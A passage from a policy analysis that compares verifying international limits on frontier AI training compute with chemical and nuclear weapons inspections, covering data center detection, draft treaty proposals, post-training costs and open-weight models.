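| Whistleblower programs | Reports from staff | Little new technology, but results depend on how many people know of a violation and how loyal they are |
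| Interviews | Inconsistencies in what staff say | Little new technology, but results depend on how well staff can lie |
| National intelligence | Informants, intercepted messages and hacking | Nothing new for major powers, but other countries cannot easily check their claims |

Work on exact replay in 2026 has filled part of the gap in the third layer, but the second layer still lacks a proven way to interpret the data it would collect.

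The layers of verification that rely on people could start soonest. Published credits list 287 contributors to OpenAI's GPT-4, 529 to Meta's Llama 3 and 1,254 to Google's Gemini, and any of them might talk. But a secret project would choose its staff carefully, and it would need fewer people as AI takes over more of the engineering.

Proposals for AI agreements reflect how unfinished the technical methods are. Koopmanschap and Barten compared eight proposals and found that seven would send inspectors to data centers, five would install tamper-proof cameras, and only four include proof of training.

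### What remains after the records are gone

Sarin leaves breakdown products in the soil even if no one keeps records, but training a model leaves no comparable residue. A chip's working memory is lost when the power goes off, and the owner can overwrite or destroy the drives. If the drives are encrypted, deleting the key makes them unreadable within seconds. The 108 hours that the host of a CWC challenge inspection may take to admit the team would be far more than enough to erase the data from a training run.

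Some indirect evidence could survive. Electricity bills might show that a building drew 10 MW for months, but not what the power was used for. Staff would remember what they had worked on. If inspectors obtained a copy of the model, its abilities might suggest that someone had broken a limit, and a lineage test might connect it to a known model. None of this would reliably show how much training compute the owner had used.

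Shavit's hashes, network taps and power meters could preserve better evidence, but only if they were already in use when the violation happened. An AI agreement would therefore require such equipment to be installed in data centers in advance and kept running. At Birjinni, by contrast, investigators found evidence almost four years after the attack, even though nobody had installed any monitoring equipment there.

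## Does training a frontier model resemble running a chemical plant?

Inspectors can install monitoring equipment in advance only at sites they know about. The sites that train frontier models are few and very large, so inspectors could find them at least as easily as the chemical plants covered by the CWC. But equipment reveals much less about how a site is used at an AI data center than at a chemical plant, because an operator can use the same chips to train a forbidden model in the morning and answer customers' questions in the afternoon.

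In his 2001 speech rejecting the biological weapons protocol, Donald Mahley argued that chemistry can be inspected because the relevant sites are few and recognizable, and an undeclared site is suspicious in itself. In the text distributed by USINFO, he added a practical test of whether an inspectorate of realistic size and skill could visit all the sites regularly.

### How many sites are there, and who owns them?

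In late November 2026, a public database from Epoch AI covered 99 AI data centers. Together they can supply 15.7 gigawatts (GW) to their computing equipment, or 20.4 GW including cooling and other overheads. For comparison, New York City's peak demand is 11 GW. The five largest sites account for 28 percent of the 15.7 GW. All five are in the United States, and each has a different owner.

| Site | Owner | Power for computing | H100-equivalents |
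|---|---|---|---|
| Colossus 2 | SpaceXAI (formerly xAI) | 1,246 MW | 1,475,000 |
| New Carlisle | Amazon | 1,037 MW | 818,000 |
| Stargate Abilene | Oracle | 824 MW | 1,019,000 |
| Prometheus | Meta | 676 MW | 770,000 |
| Fairwater Atlanta | Microsoft | 636 MW | 769,000 |

These figures are estimates, and they change quickly. Epoch AI's *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026* (2026), dated November 6, still listed New Carlisle first and Colossus 2 at 946 MW, as in September. About four in five of the power estimates should be within a factor of 1.4 of the true value. Epoch AI's *AI data centers* reports that the record for power at a single site has doubled every ten months since mid-2024. Microsoft plans to reach 2,263 MW at a site in Wisconsin in 2028.

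Few companies train frontier models. Belfield (2024), in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, expects that international oversight could focus on five to ten of them, with such training runs happening only once or twice a year. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025), in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, estimate that the top companies have around 5,000 research staff in total. In making this estimate, they refer to eight developers: OpenAI, Google, Meta, Anthropic and xAI in the United States, and DeepSeek, Alibaba and Moonshot AI in China.

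Epoch AI's *Methodology* estimates that the 99 sites held 46 percent of the world's AI computing capacity on December 3, 2026, though the true share could be from 30 to 79 percent. An earlier count covered 15 percent, but the newer one still leaves out many smaller sites.

The number of relevant sites therefore depends on the limit. As calculated earlier, a violator would need about 80,000 H100s to exceed a cap of 10<sup>27</sup> FLOP within a year. The five largest sites use about 0.9 kW per H100-equivalent. At that rate, the 99 sites hold roughly 17 million H100-equivalents, and the world holds about 37 million. The world's chips could fill at most 470 sites of 80,000 each, and the real number must be much lower because the largest sites hold many times more than 80,000. By comparison, the OPCW has 229 inspectable plants for Schedule 2 chemicals and more than 4,800 in the two less dangerous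 groups. Under a cap of 10<sup>24</sup> FLOP, 80 chips would be enough, and the relevant sites would number in the tens of thousands.

### Can outsiders recognize them?

Analysts with satellite pictures can tell a large AI data center from a warehouse more confidently than they can tell a nerve agent plant from a pesticide factory. Epoch AI's researchers read that Amazon had data centers somewhere in Madison County, Mississippi. They searched satellite pictures of the county, found a large area of newly cleared land, and recognized buildings like those at an Amazon site in Indiana.

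The method also works outside the United States. Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* (2026) follows a Huawei campus in Inner Mongolia from the first land clearing in October 2023. The researchers judged a building to be in use when colored streaks in the pictures showed that its cooling tower fans were turning. In March 2026 they also saw water vapor above some of the towers. By August they had counted three working buildings, with 170 MW and about 81,000 H100-equivalents. They left out one zone that lacked the cooling AI chips need. Huawei was not hiding the site, though. Work began with an official ceremony, and the researchers also used company disclosures.

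Some large sites are harder to recognize. Amazon's standard building can house tens of thousands of the company's AI chips but shows no obvious cooling fans from above. Substations in China are often inside ordinary-looking rectangular buildings, and the Federation of American Scientists notes that those in hot countries such as the United Arab Emirates may be indoors too. The Federation also found that satellite pictures are better for following construction at a known site than for finding a new one.

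A frontier data center therefore meets Mahley's second criterion at least as well as a chemical plant does, as long as it is well above the detection limit of roughly 10 MW and nobody has disguised it.

### Would an undeclared site look suspicious?

An AI data center's absence from a list is not currently evidence of wrongdoing. No treaty requires anyone to declare data centers, and most of the computing power missing from Epoch AI's database presumably belongs to law-abiding companies.

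An agreement could change this by requiring every site above a certain size to be declared. At Epoch AI's estimate of $38 billion per gigawatt, a 100 MW site costs about $3.8 billion, so a failure to declare one is unlikely to be an oversight. Inspectors would have grounds to demand an explanation even if they had no evidence of what the site had been used for. A university that failed to register 20 chips would more likely have made a clerical error, like those that OPCW inspectors find in about half of the plants they visit.

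High power use alone doesn't show that an undeclared building contains AI chips, because aluminum smelters also draw a great deal of power. Scher and colleagues therefore suggest that inspectors might visit every aluminum smelter to check that nobody has converted it into a data center. A short look inside would be enough, because racks of servers and their cooling equipment are unmistakable.

### How much work would there be for inspectors?

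The OPCW carried out 200 industry inspections in 2024. At that pace, an AI inspectorate could visit each of Epoch AI's 99 sites twice a year. The 2023 estimates cited earlier put the number of data centers with at least 10 MW between 335 and 1,325, and the inspectorate could visit each of those every two to seven years. Most inspectable chemical plants are likely to be visited about once every three decades.

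Even two visits a year would be far too few if inspectors relied on what they saw that day. Suppose that all the chips at Colossus 2 worked on one training run at the speed assumed in earlier examples:

1.475 × 10<sup>6</sup> chips × (4 × 10<sup>14</sup>) ≈ 5.9 × 10<sup>20</sup> FLOP per second.

The site would reach 10<sup>27</sup> FLOP in 20 days and 10<sup>24</sup> FLOP in 28 minutes. A real run would take longer, because so many chips rarely work together this efficiently and the buildings at a site may not share a network. Switching a data center to a different job mostly means loading different software, whereas a chemical plant needs weeks or months to switch from pesticides to nerve agents, and then more time to produce a militarily useful amount.

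Inspectors would therefore have to stay on site or leave instruments running there. Scher and colleagues note that the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission keeps two resident inspectors at every commercial nuclear power plant, and that the IAEA monitors more than 700 nuclear facilities with the help of over 1,400 cameras. Two resident inspectors at each of the 99 AI sites would total about 200 people. Keeping two on duty at each site at all hours would take about 1,000, since one round-the-clock post needs roughly five people. A staff of 1,000 would be several times the IAEA's 280 inspectors in 2021, but it would cost very little compared with the roughly $600 billion that the 99 sites cost to build.

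Recruiting inspectors may be harder than paying them. Mahley worried that biological weapons inspectors would need rare skills. People who can tell whether training code does what its owner claims would also be rare, and AI companies would be competing to hire them.

### What the building does not show

So frontier training passes all four tests if the limit is high and inspectors can monitor sites continuously. But those tests only establish that inspectors can find and reach the sites. At a chemical plant, the equipment and residues then help inspectors work out what the plant makes.

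A data center is like a chemical plant that can make many products and keeps no residue of any of them. In April 2025, aerial photographs showed 35 gas turbines at SpaceXAI's first Colossus site in Memphis, although the company had been offered permits for only 15. After public complaints, it began to dismantle the extra ones. The photographs helped enforce a legal limit because turbines stand outdoors and can be counted from the air. Aerial photographs don't show how many training runs take place inside. A Federation of American Scientists study found that once a data center is finished, there may be little to see from above except parked vehicles.

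The company that owns a site may not be the one using it. Epoch AI lists SpaceXAI as the owner of Colossus 1 and Anthropic as its user. Companies such as OpenAI and Anthropic rent computing power from Amazon, Oracle and others, and they often keep the arrangement for a particular site secret. One site can also run many jobs at once for several customers. An inspector who asked the owner for a list of workloads might learn only which customers had rented which chips.

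The cables between chips are a partial exception, because a data center with slow connections would be poorly suited to training a large model. But fast connections show only that the owner could train one, much as corrosion-resistant vessels show only that a factory could make weapons agents. Inspectors also can't use them to tell permitted training from prohibited training, because under a compute cap the two may differ only in how long the run continues.

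Finding a frontier data center is therefore like finding a chemical plant, but judging its use is closer to the problem in biology, where the same fermenter can make a vaccine or a weapons agent. Inspectors could check how a data center is used by verifying the workload itself, for instance by re-running parts of it. But those methods are not ready for frontier models, so for now an agreement would have to rely more on controlling where the chips are and how they are connected.

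### Gathering the chips into declared sites

Scher and colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) in the United States take this approach furthest in a draft agreement that MIRI published in November 2025. It is meant to stop anyone from building artificial superintelligence, meaning AI substantially smarter than humans at all cognitive tasks, until people can do so safely. The United States and China would lead the agreement. The drafters acknowledge that governments currently lack the political will for this.

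The draft limits training to 10<sup>24</sup> FLOP and post-training to 10<sup>23</sup>. The post-training limit is meant to prevent major changes to existing models. Anyone planning a run between 10<sup>22</sup> and 10<sup>24</sup> FLOP would have to submit all the code and data in advance, use only approved methods, and get written permission from American and Chinese inspectors at the site. The ban on larger runs would cover much of what developers already do. By mid-2025 they had trained between 50 and 100 models with more than 10<sup>24</sup> FLOP, and the Chinese model DeepSeek-V3 took about three times that limit.

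Governments would have to place every cluster of more than 16 H100-equivalents in a declared facility. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025 and, according to the draft, would need about two years to perform 10<sup>24</sup> operations. That estimate assumes a faster number format than the earlier examples do. Large data centers could stay where they are, under their existing owners. Owners of small clusters might have to move their chips into a larger facility and use them remotely, as cloud computing customers already do. Governments would update their chip registers every 90 days and give two weeks' notice before moving any chips.

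This plan would fail Mahley's first criterion badly if judged only by the number of sites it covers, because tens of thousands of places could hold more than 16 H100s. The draft would therefore move the chips so that inspectors have fewer places to visit. It also forbids governments to spread chips over so many locations that monitoring becomes infeasible. Chips can be moved because they are small and their owners can use them from anywhere, whereas a chemical treaty could hardly order an entire industry to relocate.

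The plan does less well on recognizing sites. Like Koopmanschap and Barten, Scher and colleagues think that sites with 10,000 H100-equivalents can probably be found, and they expect difficulty finding sites with fewer than 100. The text gives governments 120 days to gather all the clusters, but in an appendix Scher and colleagues expect that finding the smallest will take about two years. They also estimate that smugglers have probably brought between 100,000 and a million H100s into China, so even an honest government's records may be missing some chips.

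The draft turns Mahley's third criterion into a legal rule. Any AI development that breaks the limits without authorization "shall be assumed to have the aim of creating artificial superintelligence". Inspectors who found a secret cluster training above the limits would not have to prove what the owner intended, which was the hardest thing to establish with biological weapons.

It also directly addresses the problem of identical chips. If inspectors cannot establish that a declared cluster is obeying the rules, its owner must switch it off, because it is much easier to verify that a chip is off than to verify what a working chip is doing. This protects the agreement against weak verification technology, but it could do great harm to honest owners, who could lose the use of their chips because inspectors lacked a good method.

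The draft's provisions for hidden sites have a serious weakness, because either the United States or China could block an inspection of itself, which no single state can do under the CWC. A state would have to open a suspected site within 24 hours, far faster than under the CWC, and could receive up to 20 challenge inspections a year. But each inspection needs the consensus of the Executive Council, and those two countries are its first two members. The draft's main safeguard is that both would keep using their own intelligence agencies. An American official might therefore know that China had a secret data center, but would still have no right to enter it.

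### Inspecting only the largest clusters

Haydn Belfield of the University of Cambridge proposes a much narrower system, in which an International AI Agency would set safety standards for frontier models and check that companies and governments follow them. It would aim to make frontier development safe and share its benefits, whereas the MIRI draft would halt that development. National regulators would require a risk assessment before any training run above a threshold of about 10<sup>26</sup> FLOP. They would raise the threshold over time so that it kept covering only a handful of systems.

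Belfield wants inspections to develop gradually. Auditors would begin with the documents companies publish and with anonymized usage reports from the largest data centers. They might also send coded challenges to random chips, since a chip that responds late may be in use for an undeclared run. Later, inspectors could visit frontier data centers to check that nobody had tampered with the chips' monitoring features. Under a separate agreement, only countries that met the agency's standards could import advanced chips.

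This proposal easily meets the criteria of few sites, recognizable sites and a manageable workload, partly because it leaves out most data centers. Mahley criticized the biological protocol for the same kind of omission. At the speeds assumed earlier, a data center with 20,000 H100s could complete a run of 10<sup>26</sup> FLOP in less than five months. It would be less than a seventieth the size of Colossus 2, so a system focused on the largest clusters might never inspect it. It also wouldn't be suspicious, because thousands of chips have many lawful uses.

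The gap matters less if only the very largest models are dangerous. With a threshold of 10<sup>27</sup> FLOP, the same data center would need four years to reach it, and its model would be far behind the frontier by then. Belfield's design is well suited to ensuring that the leading companies test their biggest models, but it would be a poor way to enforce a ban on a fixed level of capability, because raising the threshold would let more and more sites reach that level without inspection.

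### Are nuclear safeguards a better model?

Belfield takes the IAEA as his main model but also mentions the OPCW as a precedent. His strongest reason is that frontier training depends on equipment that few manufacturers make. Many steps in the AI supply chain have only one to three manufacturers, while each of the dual-use goods controlled by the Nuclear Suppliers Group, an association of exporting countries, has between 6 and 59. Like uranium enrichment, frontier training is also a long and expensive process that inspectors can monitor before it yields a finished product.

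The nuclear model also suits AI because verification would require continuous monitoring, and the IAEA already relies on cameras, seals and sensors between visits. The CWC's routine inspections would be much too rare. The IAEA began with fewer powers than it has today, and its first safeguards, in the late 1950s and early 1960s, covered only research reactors and small power reactors.

Critics object that AI is software, which inspectors cannot handle like uranium. Belfield accepts this for the trained model but replies that making one still takes costly machinery and a lot of energy. His reply works for a limit on training, but it does not help once training is over and the owner can copy the weights. Inspectors can find out that enriched uranium has been taken by weighing what is left, whereas copying a model leaves the original unchanged.

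Inspectors can also measure how enriched the uranium is. Most power reactors use fuel containing 3 to 5 percent uranium-235, while weapons typically use about 90 percent, so one measurement can show whether an enrichment plant has gone beyond its declared purpose. No comparable measurement of a chip shows what it has been computing.

Other critics say that governments don't agree about the dangers of AI as they did about those of nuclear weapons in 1957. Belfield expects tests of new models to provide evidence about the dangers. To critics who say that the IAEA has failed, he cites assessments that it has been remarkably successful, though its failure to detect Iraq's secret nuclear weapons program before 1991 is still a reason for caution.

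The comparison is weakest on how much controlled material a violator needs. The physics of a nuclear bomb sets a minimum amount of uranium or plutonium, so the IAEA can keep roughly the same detection goals for decades. But the compute needed for a given level of AI ability falls as developers find better methods. Belfield concedes that his plans would be much less compelling if those methods improved greatly, or if developers learned to spread frontier training across many sites.

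## Does modifying a finished model resemble work in a biology laboratory?

Small modifications to a finished model resemble work in a biology laboratory. A few people with one rack of servers can noticeably improve a freely available model in days, and nobody outside the building could tell. But most documented modifications of this kind involve small models. The largest modifications can take more computation than the original training, so they need a site that inspectors could find.

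### Five ways to improve a finished model

In preference training, one kind of fine-tuning, the software compares two answers to the same question and shifts the model toward the better one. *Thomson* (2026), which counts computation stage by stage for the EU's AI Act, lists a preference-training stage that took 16 Nvidia B200 chips just under eight hours and used 6.8 × 10<sup>20</sup> FLOP. Fine-tuning on a large set of examples takes much more computation. *A Sovereign, Indic-First, Reasoning Model* (2026) reports about 17,200 chip-hours of this fine-tuning for a model specializing in Indian languages.

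Small reinforcement-learning runs fit on a single server. *Context-Aware RL for Agentic and Multimodal LLMs* (2026) used four H200 chips for 60 to 72 hours per run, on models with 7 or 8 billion weights. Reinforcement learning can take more computing time than the other stages of adaptation because the model generates every attempt. In *CantoneseLLM v2* (2026), it took 1,697 chip-hours, compared with 327 for all the other stages combined. Failed runs raised the reinforcement-learning total to 2,472 chip-hours, so the published figure for a successful run can be well below what the project used.

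Distillation trains a model, usually a smaller one, on another model's answers. DeepSeek used its reasoning model R1, which has 671 billion weights, to train a model with 1.5 billion. This takes about as much computing as other fine-tuning, plus the computing needed to produce the answers. The developer needs the larger model's answers but not its weights, and may be able to buy the answers from an ordinary online service.

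Adding tools takes no training. A programmer connects the model to a search engine, a database or a program that runs code. Training can then teach the model to use the tool better. *Can David Beat Goliath?* (2026) did this for document searches in about ten card-days on RTX 3090 gaming cards, or two and a half days on four cards. *RLPE* (2026) left the main model unchanged and trained a smaller one to write better instructions for it, which took 9 to 14 hours on five B200s.

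The last method is to spend more computation on each answer, by letting the model reason for longer or generating many answers and picking the best. *How Many Samples Is RL Worth?* (2026) tested the second approach on image generators. Making 16 images and keeping the best one gave most of the benefit of reinforcement learning without any training, but took 28.7 seconds per request instead of 1.75. For one model, training took about 2,000 chip-hours and would have saved computation only after about 267,000 requests. Someone who needs a few hundred good answers therefore has little reason to train the model.

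Training a model usually costs far more than modifying it afterward. Training DeepSeek's V3 model took $5.576 million worth of chip time, according to *Olmo 3* (2025). The extra training that turned V3 into R1 cost about $294,000, or 5 percent as much, according to *Tiny Model, Big Logic* (2025).

### Ten days on 16 chips

*Tiny Model, Big Logic* also describes the post-training of VibeThinker-1.5B, a reasoning model with 1.5 billion weights. Fine-tuning and reinforcement learning together took about 3,900 hours on H800s, a version of the H100 that Nvidia made for the Chinese market. At a rental price of $2 an hour, that cost less than $8,000. On 16 chips, it would take

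3,900 ÷ 16 ≈ 244 hours,

or about ten days.

Converting chip-hours into FLOP requires an assumption about how efficiently the chips ran. Epoch AI assumes 5 to 20 percent of maximum speed for reinforcement learning and 15 to 35 percent for fine-tuning. If a chip's maximum speed is 10<sup>15</sup> operations a second, 3,900 chip-hours therefore come to between 7 × 10<sup>20</sup> and 5 × 10<sup>21</sup> FLOP. The draft agreement by Scher and colleagues would allow 10<sup>23</sup> FLOP for post-training, which is 20 to 140 times as much.

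The table converts other published figures in the same way. The last row is the main training of DeepSeek-V3 at $2 per chip-hour.

| Work | Chip-hours | Time on 16 of the same chips |
|---|---|---|
| Reinforcement learning in *Context-Aware RL* | 240–288 | 15–18 hours |
| Reinforcement learning in *CantoneseLLM v2* | 1,697 | 4 days |
| Post-training of VibeThinker-1.5B | 3,900 | 10 days |
| Fine-tuning of the Indian-language model | 17,200 | 45 days |
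| Post-training of DeepSeek-R1 | 147,000 | 1 year |
| Post-training of MiniMax-M1 | 258,000 | 1.8 years |
| Main training of DeepSeek-V3 | 2.8 million | 20 years |

The times for R1 and MiniMax-M1, which has 456 billion weights, are too optimistic. Training all of a model's weights takes several times as much memory as running it, so 16 chips probably couldn't hold models of this size during training. The examples that needed little compute did so partly because their models are small. *Helix* (2026) used sixteen H100s for reinforcement learning on models with 32 billion weights, while the largest open models now have trillions.

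### Why small modifications are hard to detect

Project Bacchus, the Pentagon's secret germ plant, fit in one room and used only equipment that anyone could buy. A rack of sixteen H100s draws about 16 kW, less than a typical fast charger for electric cars. Someone modifying a model may not need to own the rack. The chips used for *RLPE* belonged to a cloud company, so a registry of chip locations would have shown them where they were supposed to be. Such work could also be done in many places, since Epoch AI finds that much of the world's AI computing power is outside the top frontier companies.

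The steps are the same for permitted and prohibited purposes. A program that trains a model to solve math problems can train it on any task that software can score. The developer changes the tasks and the scoring rule, but the chips still generate answers and adjust weights. To learn the purpose, an inspector would have to read the training examples, and there may not be many. One method described below used only 50 problems, which would fit on a few printed pages.

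Laboratory work in biology also takes practical skill, which Aum Shinrikyo lacked. Post-training takes skill too. The *Olmo 3* team had to run each stage several times to find good settings, because theory offers little guidance. But AI systems can now do some of this work. In *RSI Arena* (2026), AI agents post-trained models without human engineers. The best agent, GPT-6 Astra, closed a median of 76 percent of the gap to Nvidia's own post-trained version across 12 tests. Another agent used only 19 chip-hours, and people rated its model above two others that had each taken about 1,000. Lack of skill may therefore do less to stop a small AI project than it did to stop Aum.

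### What anyone can download

A violator's results depend heavily on the model it starts with. Anyone can download the weights of an open-weight model. In *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, Raschka (2026) measured how far these models trail the best closed models, which the public can use only through the developer's service. For each open model, he found when a closed model first reached the same score on an index that combines several tests. On December 3, 2026, the best open model was Kimi K3.1 Pro, from the Chinese company Moonshot AI. Claude Fable 5.1 had reached the same score 93 days earlier. The best American open model, Amazon's Ergo, was 177 days behind.

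Other estimates are somewhat longer. Epoch AI finds an average lag of four months since January 2026, and Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) gives 4.4 months. *How far behind are open models?* compares 17 tests and finds a lag of four to six months on public tests but eight to ten on those with secret questions. Developers can tune a model to a public test, deliberately or not, so the longer figure may better reflect how open models perform on unfamiliar work. Raschka adds that companies may have reached the same scores earlier with models they kept private.

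Even a lag of ten months is short compared with the time governments need to negotiate a treaty, so any agreement would begin with strong models already on many computers.

### Why nobody can recall a released model

A developer that keeps a model's weights private can withdraw the model, add safeguards later or cut off a customer. Once it publishes the weights, it controls only its own copy. Removing the file from a website does not delete the copies people have downloaded, and people can ignore the license. Scher and colleagues consider it infeasible to prevent people from using released models, so they propose that governments prevent large modifications to them.

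Further training can also make a model more capable after its release. Cognition, an American company that makes AI programming tools, applied more reinforcement learning to Moonshot's open model Kimi K3. According to Cognition's *Introducing SWE-2* (2026), the training raised the model's score on one programming test, FrontierCode, from 44.2 to 50.0 percent, within a point of Claude Fable 5.1's score.

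This is a problem for agreements that require a test before release. The test measures what the model can do at the time. A developer that keeps the weights can repeat the test after each change, but if it releases them, testers have to predict what outsiders could turn the model into over the following years, perhaps with methods nobody has invented yet.

### Do small modifications add new abilities?

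Many researchers suspect that reinforcement learning mostly draws out what the original model, or base model, can already do. In *Rethinking RL for LLM Reasoning*, Akgül, Kannan and colleagues (2026) tested this on four pairs of models, each a base model and a version trained on math with reinforcement learning. They had the base model solve problems and checked, at each word or part of a word, what the trained version would have written next. The two models' choices differed at only 1 to 4 percent of positions. At those positions, the trained version's choice was almost always among the base model's five most likely options.

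When the researchers replaced only those choices, the base model scored exactly as well as the trained version. The match itself is not very surprising, because swapping in every differing choice reproduces the trained version's answer. It is more informative that so few swaps were needed. Random replacements did not help.

The researchers then built a substitute for reinforcement learning that trains on 50 problems. It raised the average score of one model with 7 billion weights on six math tests from 35 to 47 percent, and cost about $5. A full reinforcement-learning run reached 48.5 percent at an estimated cost of $6,300. *What Broke & Why* (2026) also found that reinforcement learning made models more likely to solve a problem on the first try, but no more likely to solve it at least once in 64 tries.

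Results from industry suggest the opposite. Before SWE-2, Cognition built SWE-1.7 from Kimi K2.7, which had already been through extensive reinforcement learning. Further reinforcement learning raised its FrontierCode score from 30.1 to 42.3 percent. Pan, Baronio and colleagues (2026), in *SWE-1.7*, take this as evidence against a "post-training ceiling". Epoch AI also argues that more reinforcement learning can let a model do tasks it could not do before, however much computation it used per answer.

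These findings may be compatible. The evidence for drawing out existing abilities comes mainly from math and from fairly small models and runs, while Cognition trained a far larger model on computing clusters on three continents. The $5 method works only on problems that the base model sometimes solves, because the model learns by comparing right and wrong attempts. A small project can probably make an existing ability much more reliable, but adding a new ability probably takes a large project. Even Cognition's gains had limits. Its model, SWE-2, scored 27 percent on Terminal-Bench 4, a harder test of computer work, while Claude Fable 5.1 scored 56 percent.

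If small modifications only make abilities more reliable, most of the danger is already in the weights when the developer releases them. That would be a reason to control releases more strictly than small training runs. Someone who can recognize a correct answer could ask the base model 64 times and pick it out, but a model that is right the first time would still greatly help someone who can't.

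### Reinforcement learning at frontier scale

Cursor, another maker of programming tools, built its model Composer 2.5 on the open model Kimi K2.5. Cursor's *Introducing Composer 2.5* describes the additional training, which included reinforcement learning on 25 times as many artificially created tasks as were used for the previous version. Cursor says that 85 percent of the model's total computation went into this additional training and the rest went into the base model.

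Suppose that the base model took 3 × 10<sup>24</sup> FLOP, about as much as DeepSeek-V3. The additional training would then have taken

3 × 10<sup>24</sup> × 85 ÷ 15 = 1.7 × 10<sup>25</sup> FLOP.

At the speed assumed in earlier examples, this would take 16 H100s more than 80 years and 10,000 H100s about seven weeks. Satellites can find sites with roughly 10,000 H100s or more. Modifications on this scale therefore resemble running a chemical plant more than working in a biology laboratory.

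Finding the site would not show what it was doing, because most of the chips in a reinforcement-learning run are generating answers. In the longer runs of *CantoneseLLM v2*, generating answers took 81 to 87 percent of the time. *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs* (2025) assigned 64 of 80 chips to it. On a power meter, those 64 chips might look much like chips serving customers.

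This complicates Scher and colleagues' plan for monitoring chips, which starts by distinguishing training from the use of existing models. One difference is that chips keep receiving new weights during training. Inspectors who monitored the network could look for those transfers, but they would have to do so wherever chips were used to answer questions.

### Running the modified model

A modified model still needs chips to run. Kimi K3 has 2.8 trillion weights, which at one byte each would alone fill the memory of 35 H100s. The draft agreement's limit of 16 H100-equivalents for undeclared clusters also counts memory, so nobody could legally run the model this way outside a declared facility. Storing each weight in half a byte would still take 18 H100s, which is over the limit.

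Doing the work of thousands of programmers, or answering millions of questions, would take far more chips, and generating several answers and choosing the best multiplies the number again. But small models don't need this much hardware. VibeThinker's weights take up 1.5 gigabytes at one byte each, which fits on an ordinary laptop. Epoch AI also points out that the computing power needed to reach a given level of ability falls quickly, so a task that needs 35 chips today may need far fewer later.

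How much this objection matters therefore depends on the harm an agreement is meant to prevent. The objection is strong if the harm requires a huge number of copies of a model working at once, much as a chemical arsenal requires tons of agent. But a shortage of chips offers little protection if a few good answers from the model would be enough to cause the harm.

### Limits on releases and on post-training

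Governments could forbid developers to release the weights of models above some level of ability. Open releases are easy to detect because the developer has to tell people where to download the file. But a release cannot be undone once it is detected, so the rule would have to deter developers or require approval in advance. It would also do nothing about weights that a developer shared secretly or a thief stole.

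A ban on open models would need to cover China as well as the United States, since the leading open model is Chinese. Political support is uncertain even in Washington, which recently debated such a ban and decided against it, according to Mozilla. If a ban began in December 2026, the public would still have open models about as good as the best closed models of early September.

The separate post-training limit in the draft by Scher and colleagues would apply to any further training of a model made before the agreement. It fits reasonably well with the draft's limit on chips. At the efficiency Epoch AI assumes for reinforcement learning, 16 H100s would need one to four years to reach 10<sup>23</sup> FLOP. A violator who wanted to finish sooner would have to gather more chips, which the agreement would already forbid outside declared sites.

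The limit would clearly forbid a project like Composer 2.5, which used about 170 times the permitted computation if the estimate above is right. DeepSeek-R1 is a borderline case. Its 147,000 chip-hours come to between 2.6 × 10<sup>22</sup> and 1.1 × 10<sup>23</sup> FLOP at the same assumed efficiency, so inspectors would need detailed records of the run, not just the chip-hours, to tell whether it had exceeded the limit. The draft applies the limit to each run separately, so inspectors would also have to watch for developers who improved one model through a series of smaller runs.

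The draft defines training as computation that adjusts a model's weights, so its limit doesn't cover improvements that come from new tools, better instructions or more computation per answer. Scher and colleagues also say that a discovery that made fine-tuning much more productive would pose a major risk to the agreement and could come with little warning.

Lowering the limit would not solve the problem. Governments might have to set it at about 10<sup>21</sup> FLOP to catch a project like VibeThinker, and a single H100 could do that much computation in a month. The rule would then cover many ordinary university projects, and inspectors would have no practical way to find the people who ignored it.

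## Will frontier AI stay concentrated in large data centers?

The most capable models will probably still come from very large data centers for the rest of this decade. But the amount of hardware needed to train a model of a given ability falls several-fold each year, so smaller and smaller sites will be able to train models that only giant ones can train today. An inspectorate that watched only the giant sites could track the leading developers but miss everyone who repeated their work at smaller sites a few years later.

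### The frontier keeps growing

Epoch AI's *Trends in AI* finds that the training compute of frontier language models has grown fivefold a year since 2020. If that growth continued until 2030, the largest models would use about 3,000 times as much training compute as today's, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*. Most of the growth comes from spending. Training costs rise 3.5-fold a year, and each dollar spent on AI chips buys 49 percent more performance than the year before, which together increase compute about 5.2-fold a year (3.5 × 1.49).

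The largest sites have grown too. Epoch AI reports that the record for computing capacity at a single site has doubled every seven months since August 2024, when the largest site held about 80,000 H100-equivalents. Colossus 2 now holds about 1.5 million, and Meta plans 3.7 million at its Hyperion site by January 2028.

Developers have also lengthened their training runs, but this source of growth is running out. A run that lasts too long produces a worse model than one that starts later with better chips and methods. Epoch AI puts the useful maximum at about nine months and expects frontier runs to reach it around 2027. After that, developers will have to add chips faster or accept slower growth.

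Limited electricity could stop AI developers from putting all their chips in one place. A power company may be able to supply 1 GW to a single site but not 10 GW. Epoch AI's *Could decentralized training solve AI's power problem?* describes how to split a 10 GW training run among 23 sites in the eastern United States, each near a gas power plant with 300 to 800 MW to spare. The sites would need 4,800 kilometers of dedicated fiber-optic cable. This network would cost about $410 million, less than 1 percent of the cost of building the data centers, and using it would add at most five days to a 100-day run.

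Epoch AI expects companies to prefer single sites where they can get the power, because a split run is harder to manage. Even if they split their runs, the smallest of the 23 sites would draw 30 times the roughly 10 MW below which satellites stop being useful. Inspectors could still find every site, but they would have to add up the work done at all of them.

### The same ability needs less hardware each year

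Better algorithms and training data reduce the compute needed to reach a given level of ability. Researchers agree that the reduction is fast but disagree about the rate. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* cites a range of two- to sixfold a year. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* compares three sources that all give roughly three- to fourfold. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* gives a best guess of tenfold, with an 80 percent chance that the true figure is between twofold and 50-fold. MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* gets 60-fold by one method and 16-fold by another, and estimates about 20-fold for the coming year.

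The estimates vary so much because they rest on few models, and developers often keep the training compute of those models secret. Extrapolating from one pair of models can give an absurd result. OpenAI released GPT-5 about a month after xAI released Grok 4, and GPT-5 performed about as well with roughly a fifth of the compute. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) points out that treating this as a monthly trend would imply a 5<sup>12</sup>, or 244 million-fold, improvement a year.

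Some of the measured progress might not help a violator much because it comes from distillation, which trains a smaller model to imitate a larger one. DistilBERT, an early distilled model, kept 97 percent of a larger model's abilities with about 3 percent of its training compute. But someone has to train the larger model first, so this shortcut would not be available if an agreement prevented that training.

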